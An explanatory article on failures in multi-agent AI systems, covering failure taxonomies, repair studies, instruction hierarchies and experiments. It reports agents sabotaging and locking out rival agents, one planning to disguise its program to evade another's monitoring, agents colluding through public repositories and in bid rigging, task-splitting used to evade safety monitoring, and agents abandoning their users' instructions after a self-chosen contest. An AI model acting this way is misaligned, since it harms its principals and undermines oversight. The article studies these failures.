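# Coordination failures among interacting AI agents

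## Why a team of agents can fail when each agent works

Coordination failures among AI agents are bad outcomes caused by how several agents affect one another. They can happen even when every agent does roughly what it was instructed to do. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow.

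Two or more agents form an agent team when the work of one affects the work of another, even if nobody designed them to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations had deliberately linked agents with different jobs. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents at once. But agents acting for different employees could still end up working in the same document, calendar or codebase. Copies of one model also count as separate agents, because each copy works from its own context, the text it has received and produced so far.

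People split work among agents partly for speed, since ten agents can search ten archives in the time one agent needs for one. An agent with a single role also needs only the instructions and documents for that role. Separate agents can hold separate permissions, so that the agent that places an order cannot also pay for it, a precaution companies have long taken with their staff. Sometimes a team of agents forms without anyone really choosing it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that departments tend to automate on their own, so that hiring one person then involves a personnel agent, an IT agent and a payroll agent.

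### How agents are connected

In the most orderly arrangement, a coordinator agent divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines the results. Each worker usually sees only its own part. If the coordinator divides the task badly, the mistake affects every worker's part, and no worker is well placed to notice it.

Agents can also work in a chain, where each one passes its result to the next. A handoff is the transfer of one agent's output to another agent as input. Coordinators also depend on handoffs, but in a chain there may be no agent that has information about the whole task.

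Agents can also work as peers, with nobody in charge, and act on shared state, meaning files, memory, queues or accounts that several agents can read or change. Peers can influence one another without ever exchanging a message, as when one edits a file that another reads an hour later. This seems to be the hardest arrangement for current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

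### Three failures in one office

A hypothetical company has three agents. The stock agent tracks the equipment in the storeroom and sends out a weekly note. The purchasing agent reads the note and orders what is missing. The finance agent checks orders against the budget and pays the suppliers. The agents form a chain, and they also share state because all three write to the same order ledger. Twenty-five new employees start on Monday, and each needs a laptop and a monitor.

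Researchers sort the failures of such teams into many types (a Berkeley catalogue lists 14), but three broad kinds are enough to understand most cases.

A misleading message leads the agent that receives it to treat something false as true. The simplest cause is honest error, as when a stock agent misreads a count of 21 laptops and reports 12. An honest error can also arise when two agents understand a word differently. In an example that Reid and colleagues devised in 2025, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation.

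Omissions are harder to spot because everything in the message can be true. Suppose the storeroom really does hold 12 laptops. The stock agent reports 12 but leaves out the 30 that will arrive on Thursday. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a travel assistant passes on a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney without a departure airport or cabin class. Instead of asking, the booking agent relies on its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Language models often fill gaps with plausible details, so an omission by one agent can easily lead the next to make something up.

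Deliberate deception requires a sender whose own information contradicts its message and a goal that the false message serves. Suppose the company scores the stock agent on how rarely the shelves run empty. The agent's records show 12 laptops, but it reports 2 so that the order goes out today. The purchasing agent cannot distinguish this from a miscount by reading the message alone. An investigator would need the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and actions. Even the trace may not show whether the agent meant to deceive, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what it then does. A form with required fields would catch many omissions, but it would not stop an agent from deliberately entering false information.

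Instructions conflict when they cannot all be carried out. If someone tells a purchasing agent on Thursday to get monitors by Monday and to use only a five-day delivery service, the agent has both instructions in its context, so it may notice the conflict and ask a person. This is less likely when the instructions go to different agents. Suppose the head of IT tells the purchasing agent to buy laptops only from a supplier with a good repair service, and the finance director has told the finance agent to pay only suppliers on an approved list. The purchasing agent orders from a supplier that meets the IT requirement but is not on the list, the finance agent blocks the payment, and the supplier cancels. The purchasing agent sees a failed order and places it again. Both agents are following their instructions, but neither has seen the instruction that would explain what the other is doing. If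 each then looks for a way around the other, the conflict gets worse.

A cascade is a sequence in which one agent's error or action triggers further errors or actions by others. In the earlier example, a note accurately reported 12 laptops but left out the 30 on their way. The purchasing agent compares 12 laptops with 25 new employees and orders 30 more. The finance agent adds this order to the earlier one and finds that the month's equipment budget is gone. Its standing rule for that case is to hold all further equipment orders until next month, including the order for 25 monitors. On Monday the company has 72 laptops in the storeroom or on the way for 25 people, and no monitors.

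Each step was reasonable given what the agent could see. The only flaw a manager would find in the records is that the stock agent didn't mention a delivery, and nobody had told it to report deliveries. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for the extreme version, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no single step is decisive.

More often, one agent makes a mistake and no other agent corrects it. Each extra handoff can introduce an error, and agents seem to be poor at catching errors made earlier in the process. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

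A real case shows how shared state can keep a cascade going. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies have their own computers and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of replying that there was no list. Reid and colleagues recount that every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, while people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Another Claude model tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. This is one episode with models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But the agents' inference was not stupid, because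 a file with the right name is usually decent evidence that somebody made the thing it is named after.

### What tests of single agents miss

A failure is emergent when testing each agent alone cannot reveal it. The missing monitors are an example. In separate tests, the stock agent counts a storeroom correctly, the purchasing agent orders more laptops when told there are 12 for 25 new employees, and the finance agent holds new orders when shown an exhausted budget. All three pass, and the problem appears only when they run together in a week when a delivery is in transit.

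Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists cascading failures and information leaks among the dynamics that safety tests of single agents cannot predict. But many team failures are not emergent in this sense. If the stock agent misreads numbers, a test of that agent will show it, and the team only adds the spread of the error.

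The best evidence that a team of agents can behave worse than a single agent comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the team was a consultancy whose members emailed one another and produced a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US regulators had acted against companies, so that one obvious way to make a profit was harmful. For instance, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher margins, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for adherence to the published principles that Anthropic uses in training.

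Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote better business proposals than single agents did, but less ethical ones. Single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused the job more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Excluding all refusals still left a gap of 2.3 points. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

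The emails suggest this happened because agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, kept to those assignments, whereas an agent with the whole problem in its context considered who might get hurt. When some team members did raise concerns, the others ignored these and left them out of later emails. None of this would show up in a test of the projections agent, because there is nothing wrong with making financial projections.

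The experiment partly supports the idea that better models will solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks shrank to about a tenth of its former size. On a programming task, building a news recommendation system, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap did not shrink. The researchers found no comparable gap in two OpenAI models, but one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and the other struggled to send emails in the right format, so these results are weak evidence either way. Good behaviour in a single agent sometimes carries over to the team, but finding out whether it does requires testing the team.

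People can also exploit the gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other Claude agents. Anderson says Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm when it was spread out this way.

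### Teams that cooperate too well

In most of the failures so far, the team failed at its own task, as when the company wanted equipped employees and did not get them. A team can also work together smoothly towards something its principals did not want. Suppose the finance agent is there to check every purchase independently. After a few weeks, the purchasing agent starts to mark its orders "already checked", and the finance agent starts to approve any order with that mark. Orders now go through in seconds and nobody complains, but the company has lost the independent check it wanted when it separated the two agents.

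*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure to cooperate "miscoordination" when the agents have the same goal and "conflict" when their goals differ. It uses "collusion" for unwelcome cooperation, such as between competitors in a market. A case from August 2026 looks like a kind of collusion. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, running in separate evaluations, had coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

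Miscoordination and collusion call for different responses, which can conflict. Miscoordination usually causes visible damage, and better communication between the agents often helps. But better communication also makes collusion easier, and collusion may look like excellent teamwork.

### Distributed AI before language models

Researchers met many of these problems decades before language models. In the 1980s, a field called cooperative distributed problem solving studied networks of programs that had to work together on problems beyond any one of them, a definition given by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*. Typical applications were sensor networks and air traffic control. No program had all the information, and often there was no controller. In *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, Corkill and Lesser gave each program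 a high-level plan for cooperation, which it had to balance against its own view of what the problem needed. These programs traditionally exchanged messages in fixed formats. In one common scheme, a program announced a job, others submitted bids, and two of them agreed on a contract. A bid could be mistaken, but the receiver could not confuse it with an order. Today's agents mostly exchange free text, and an agent may read any text as an instruction. Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume a request from another agent is properly authorized. If a supplier prints "reorder now to keep your discount" on a delivery slip, and the stock agent copies the slip into its weekly note, the purchasing agent may place an order that nobody at the company asked for.

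## The Berkeley catalogue of failed team runs

The 14 failure types mentioned earlier come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in March 2025 and revised that October. It remains the reference catalogue for failures of agent teams, and researchers were still applying it to new runs in October 2026. Its failure rates are out of date because they come mostly from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, but its categories are less dated.

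The researchers collected more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for running agent teams. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents play the staff of a small software company. AG2's agents solve maths problems, AppWorld's operate simulated phone apps, and HyperAgent's repair bugs in existing code. The agents in Magentic-One and OpenManus work on general tasks.

### How far to trust the labels

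People read 150 of the traces closely. They started without a list of failure types, wrote down whatever went wrong, and grouped their notes until further traces revealed no new types. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and rewrote the definitions wherever they had disagreed. By the end, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance. If p is the share of cases on which they agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. If two annotators each mark a failure as present in half of all traces, they would agree on half the traces by chance, so a kappa of 0.88 requires agreement on 94%. If each marks the failure in only one trace in ten, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same kappa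 requires almost 98%.

The 0.88 is high, but it measures agreement among people who had argued out the definitions together. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from the most common Berkeley types and reached only 0.62 when they had to name the main category for each failure. This is harder than deciding whether a failure is present, and the main category is probably what someone repairing a team most wants to know.

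The Berkeley researchers used OpenAI's model o1 to label the remaining traces, giving it the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is more informative, because most failure types are absent from most traces and a judge could match most of the human labels by rarely marking anything. AI judges in *MAESTRO* (2026) disagreed with one another about the finer causes of failure, although they saw only a team's final answer and the correct answer. The group totals below are therefore more reliable than the shares of the rare types.

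### The 14 types

The shares come from the October 2025 version and are percentages of all the failures labelled, so they add up to about 100.

| Group | Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent does a job assigned to another | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
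| | Loss of history | An agent loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of when to stop | An agent carries on after the task should have ended | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A discussion restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when a message is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts to something else | 7.4% |
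| | Withheld information | An agent keeps back a fact that another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The team stops before finishing | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
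| | Incorrect verification | A check passes something wrong | 9.1% |

An earlier version put the three groups at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. Those figures still appear in other work, for instance in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

One run can contain several failures, so the percentages differ when runs are counted instead of failures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) recounts the released dataset of 1,642 traces and reports a design failure in 58.1% of them, a misalignment between agents in 53.3% and a verification failure in 55.2%. About a quarter contain no labelled failure. AG2 supplied 597 of the traces, and in 95% of these the record shows no change of speaker. Another 30 come from OpenManus, which ran as a single planning agent. More than a third of the supposed team traces therefore show no handoffs.

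A single agent can also commit most of these failures. The four most common types (repeating steps, acting against one's own reasoning, not knowing when to stop and disobeying the task) make up 53% of the total, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies all four to single agents that operate a computer. It drops disobeying the role, because an agent working alone has no other agent's role to take over. The Berkeley shares therefore describe what goes wrong in teams, but they are a poor guide to how much of it a single agent would have avoided.

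### Facts that never arrive

Three types of failure directly concern messages and together account for just under a tenth of the failures. In each, an agent acts without a fact it needs, but the types differ in where communication of that fact failed.

An agent withholds information when it has a fact and doesn't send it, like the stock agent that left 30 laptops out of its note. An agent ignores input when it receives a fact and acts as if it hadn't. An agent fails to ask for clarification when it receives something plainly incomplete and guesses the rest, as the booking agent did with the trip to Sydney. Loss of history can look the same from outside, because the agent had the fact and later lost it from its context. A fix for one of these failures often doesn't help with the others. For instance, required fields in a form won't make the receiver read them.

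In one AppWorld run, two of these failures made each other worse. A supervisor agent needed contact details from a phone app and told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. It did not tell the supervisor about the required format, and the supervisor did not ask. More attempts failed in the same way until the team gave up. Either agent could probably have saved the run by raising the question of the username format.

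Ignored input is harder to spot because a team can still get the right answer without it. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied teams whose roles and connections an algorithm had tuned for one subject, then gave them questions on another. In one run, an agent called the Validator received a colleague's answer and, instead of checking it, solved the question from scratch. An AI judge sorted the failures in 100 logs from these teams into the Berkeley types, and 59.1% of the failures concerned roles or connections between agents.

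Yet a team tuned on legal cases got 41.8% of science questions right, slightly more than the 38.9% of a team tuned on science. The legal team's agents had largely stopped following their roles. A measure of how closely each agent's output fitted its role was only 22% as high on the science questions as on legal ones. This measure is crude, since it only compares how similar texts are. Still, the most likely explanation is that the underlying model could answer many of the questions by itself and the teamwork added little.

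Agents may also use advice better when they have asked for it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the Berkeley types to failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. On a set of software bugs, ignored input became a substantial problem when the consultations were imposed on the agent. It was much less common on a set of customer-service tasks, so the pattern does not hold for every kind of task.

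Withheld information is the rarest type of failure, at 0.85%, but annotators can apply the label only if the trace shows that the agent had the fact, so the figure can miss cases. A later study of 3,211 failed discussions gives better evidence about facts that agents never share. The percentages also don't reflect how serious each failure was. An agent that repeats a step usually wastes a little money, while the phone agent's silence ended the run.

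### Repairs, and the case that better models won't be enough

The Berkeley researchers tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev, using GPT-4o throughout. They tested it on 32 small programs, such as a two-player chess game, and the original team of agents got 8 right. Rewriting the prompts so that agents kept to their roles and respected the hierarchy raised this to 11. Changing the structure raised it to 13. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but the researchers made the work loop back until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, up to a fixed number of rounds. The increase from 8 to 13 is a gain of 15.6 percentage points, though with only 32 programs it could be partly due to chance.

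With GPT-4o, a better prompt raised the AG2 team's accuracy on 200 maths problems from about 84% to 89%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier did about as well. With the older GPT-4, splitting the work made no significant difference.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, cite later gains of up to 53% from adding an agent that summarises the conversation for the others, or from strict stopping rules enforced outside the model. They don't give the starting score, so the figure can't be compared with ChatDev's 15.6 points.

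The Berkeley researchers concluded from their repairs that better models alone will not cure the failures. The results improved while the model stayed the same, so part of the trouble must lie in how people organise the agents. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can still fail together if the structure is bad. But a repair that helps a weak model does not show how a strong model would have done without it. After the best repair, 19 of the 32 programs still failed, so better organisation was not enough either.

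Newer runs seem to support only half of the claim. Sebin and colleagues labelled 310 traces of an agent, built with OpenAI's Codex, that looked for the causes of IT outages. On average, the agent found 75.5% of what it should have found with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Failed runs contained 2.6 different types of failure with Gemini and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. Loss of history affected 24% of the GPT-OSS runs and none of the Gemini runs. So a better model eliminated one of the Berkeley failure types, at least on these tasks. However, these runs used a single agent with tools, while the Berkeley runs used teams.

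The rerun also supports the point about weighing failures. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, the most common failure type in the Berkeley catalogue. This is because someone diagnosing an outage often has good reason to query the same metric twice.

Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports figures for the same three models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS. Some of this link is true by definition, since an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it has verified incorrectly. Finding out what causes a failure requires an experiment such as fault injection, in which researchers plant an error and watch what follows. But Gemini's result suggests that checking remains a weakness even when forgetting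 is no longer a problem.

Whether agents coordinate at all seems to depend on something other than general ability. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had a shared store but were not told to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 valid runs, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49. Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in all 40 of its runs and the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 in only 2 of 50, although the two had different effort settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never coordinated. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store, which is a matter of default behavior more than skill. Upgrading a team's model might therefore improve the agents' individual work but worsen their coordination.

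The catalogue is limited by being a fixed list as well as by its age. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that no fixed list can anticipate failures tied to particular roles or subjects, such as a programming agent choosing a quick greedy method for a problem that needs a different algorithm. They had language models draw up a separate list from each system's own traces. Among the lists for six subjects, two lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries. The Berkeley list still worked nearly as well in practice. A coding agent solved 70% of its tasks when it checked its work against the new kind of list, compared with 68% using the Berkeley list and 60% using free-form reflection.

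### Agents that serve different principals

Every team in the Berkeley dataset worked for one principal, usually in one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for different principals. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with private documents, tools and credentials. It could find other agents in a directory but could reach them only through messages. The scenarios ranged from legal work in which everyone wanted the same result to negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The researchers derived A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure types published in October 2026, from more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

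Seven of the 20 have no Berkeley equivalent. Two concern finding help. An agent contacts a peer only when the task names what that peer holds, or it wrongly concludes that it lacks an ability. Three concern records. An agent declares a document missing although a peer it never contacted has it, two parties file accounts that should agree but don't, or nobody can trace a final action to the person who authorised it. The other two are collusion against rules that the principals rely on, and acting on an approval that has expired or hasn't yet taken effect.

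In one run, an agent reviewing a fee letter reported that the related commitment letter was unavailable, although a teammate had it. The agent had not contacted any of its three teammates. The team's memo still scored 0.74 out of 1 because the grading focused on the finished document and gave little weight to how the team had worked.

Some of the new failure types depend less on having separate principals than their label suggests. In one scenario, an agent had web access, but the sandbox blocked its built-in browsing tool, so it told its colleagues that it could not look up a football result. Another agent with the same access found the score by running a shell command. An agent working alone could make the same mistake, but in a team, colleagues who believe it also stop trying.

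Collusion requires agents with separate interests. In a simulated car market, no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it. With that encouragement, buyers running on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 agreed to hold back competing bids. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused under the same instructions, and Opus called the proposal "bid rigging and market allocation".

Withholding a useful fact is a failure among agents that share a goal, but a negotiator is supposed to withhold its lowest acceptable price and fails by revealing it. In one dispute over a service outage, the vendor's agent disclosed a confidential finding about the cause to resist part of the client's claim. Both sides then filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. A Berkeley annotator looking for withheld information would not have flagged the disclosure.

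The strongest support for the claim about better models comes from how these agents checked one another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim, although some repeated a calculation. Noticing a contradiction didn't always help either. One shopping agent wanted eight tents, but the merchant's agent said that only two were left and more would take 18 days. The shopping agent pointed out that this conflicted with the warehouse's public shipping board. The merchant's agent refused to give stock figures, and the shopping agent gave up without buying, although the warehouse had 40 tents. Because AI agents did much of the labelling, with people checking the most important labels, and each model ran mainly in its own developer's software, the study shows that current models still fail in these ways but not how often each model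 does.

Three Berkeley types are missing from the new taxonomy: loss of history, conversation reset and step repetition. Shekkizhar and colleagues say these depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. This is less convincing for repetition, since the same study describes agents that kept asking a peer for something after being told it was unavailable. The researchers classified this as failure to use a peer's reply. They also aimed to exclude general flaws of the models, so the three types are probably missing as much because of how the categories were drawn as because of any change in the agents.

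## Three agents given incompatible instructions

The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied could mislead one another, but their sealed environments kept them from damaging one another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment without that protection. No single outcome could satisfy all three agents' instructions, and each agent had full control over the program they all needed to change.

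### The set-up

Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, its agentic coding tool. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a backend written in Python. Anthropic told one copy to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

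A program can exist in three languages, but only one version can serve as the live backend, so at most one of the three users could get what they asked for. The agents also had root access, the unlimited rights of an administrator, so each could undo the others' work and even lock them out.

### How the sabotage began

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds a Go program running in its place. It reinstalls the Rust version, and the Go program comes back. The agent correctly concludes, on good evidence, that somebody is replacing its work on purpose, but it has no evidence of what the purpose is. The Go agent is obeying its user, just as the Rust agent is.

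All the models that Anthropic tested quickly and wrongly assumed that others meant to obstruct them, and they began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. Agents shut down one another's programs, automated the shutdowns and disabled one another's accounts. Some planted harmful code that looked as though another agent had written it. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone.

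The agents' mistaken belief that others were working against them soon became true. Each defensive step, such as disabling another agent's account, gave the others better evidence of hostility, and they responded with stronger steps. The purchasing and finance agents could have fallen into a similar escalating conflict over the unapproved supplier, but the three agents here had the means to do real damage.

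Some agents suspected that their rivals were not enemies. A Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' administrator rights and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then compared this with an endless cycle of competing reinstallations that would leave the live system unusable. The comparison made the attack look almost responsible, but it left out the option of asking somebody which language the backend should be in.

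### Force, withdrawal, truce or stalemate

Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds. A run ended by force when an agent locked the others out. It ended in passivity when all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue. It ended in a truce when all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They wrote apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, then admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

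With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out. Anthropic suspects that these two older models did badly because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic's count of truces includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner. A settlement within two hours can also be too slow, since two hours of agents shutting down one another's programs would be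 a serious outage on a server with real customers.

Mythos 5 may also have found it easier to reach a truce because it was negotiating with copies of itself. An offer that one copy finds fair will probably seem fair to the other two. Agents from different companies might settle less often, but Anthropic did not test any. The results also don't show whether the truces came from training for cooperation or from general ability, which matters for predicting what the next model will do.

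The experiment also doesn't show how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers created the conflict and granted the root access, two conditions that seldom occur together in ordinary use. It reasonably treats the experiment as a stress test.

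### When the losers give up their users' instructions

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest between the Rust, Go and TypeScript versions. In one of these runs, the Rust agent favoured a contest after working out that Rust would probably win. It described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measurements that would seem neutral to the others, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or picking measurements that suited its own side. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

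This was arguably a success, since the sabotage stopped and the company had one working backend. Two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever happened, so their disappointment alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong. A manager with three rival plans might well have ordered the same comparison, and the Rust agent's motives don't make its measurements false.

But the manager would have had the authority to make performance the deciding factor. The users may have had other reasons for their choices. Perhaps the person who asked for Go had a staff of Go programmers, and the person who asked for TypeScript wanted the backend in the same language as the company's web pages. A speed test would reveal neither reason. The Rust agent could also predict the winner, so choosing the test was close to choosing the result. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*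 describes the outcome as a successful truce but a failed delegation.

That seems right. Although the contest was a good way to stop a fight, it was a bad way to decide whose instructions to follow. Its result may even be harder to correct than a lockout, because a user whose agent has lost its account will soon learn that something is wrong, while a user whose agent conceded may get a polite report that the Rust version performed best. The finance agent that approved every order marked "already checked" failed in a similar way.

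The agents could have kept nearly all the benefits by running the same contest and sending the results to the three users with a question. Anthropic's outcome measure would count either approach as a truce, because the agents only have to agree, whether they ask a person or decide for themselves. A more useful score would record who made the final decision. Anthropic does recognise the underlying problem, and wants agents that can work unsupervised but also notice when they should stop and defer to a person.

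### How a single agent ranks its instructions

Developers already have a standard method for handling conflicting instructions within one agent. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The system message, written by the operator (the company that deploys the agent), ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool outputs, such as web pages and files the agent reads. When two instructions conflict, the agent should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

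The software around a model labels every message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model learns in training to give some roles priority over others. OpenAI's published rules for its models distinguish five levels of authority.

The hierarchy is largely a security measure. Under it, the supplier's "reorder now" on a delivery slip could not override the operator's rules about what to buy, and a user could not cancel the operator's safety rules by asking the agent to ignore them.

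With only two levels, this can work very well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 passed more than 99% of tests such as refusing to reveal its system message. But a working agent reads many more sources, including project files, saved notes and messages from other agents, and these often share a role label even though people trust them to different degrees.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could handle finer rankings. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. Each ranked instruction has a number, and when two conflict, the model must follow the one with the lower number. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a programming problem while following style rules. One rule might require indentation with tabs, another with two spaces and another with four. The researchers assigned the ranks at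 random, so the model could not guess from the rules' content which one ranked highest. The other 426 tasks add conflicts to instructions for 46 real agents.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These models are from early 2026, so current ones probably do better. The scoring is also strict, because a model fails a task if it breaks a single winning instruction, and coding tasks have six on average. A model that followed each one 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 61% of the coding tasks, even if its code always worked. GPT-5.4 scored roughly that on the coding tasks when it reasoned at high effort, and 15.5% without reasoning.

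Zhang and colleagues compared coding tasks with six levels and no conflicts to tasks with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The 12-level tasks also contained more instructions in total, so the added levels may not account for all of the drop.

More worryingly, the models reacted to details that should not matter. When the researchers replaced the ranks with scores, where the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the coding tasks. For five of six models, small changes to the scores changed the result of at least 8% of tasks, even though the order of the scores stayed the same. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a company that relies on such a ranking would want the same answer whether a rule scores 82 or 84,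 if the order stayed the same.

### Position often matters more than rank

An instruction's source affects several things at once. For example, a system message comes first, carries the system role and usually reads like a company policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these influences with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that a model cannot follow together. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how the instructions reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

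In one scenario, a model receives a different instruction for how to write data field names from each of five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before replying. When the same lines were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Which line a model follows can therefore depend on whether a programmer joined the two into one message, a choice few users would know about.

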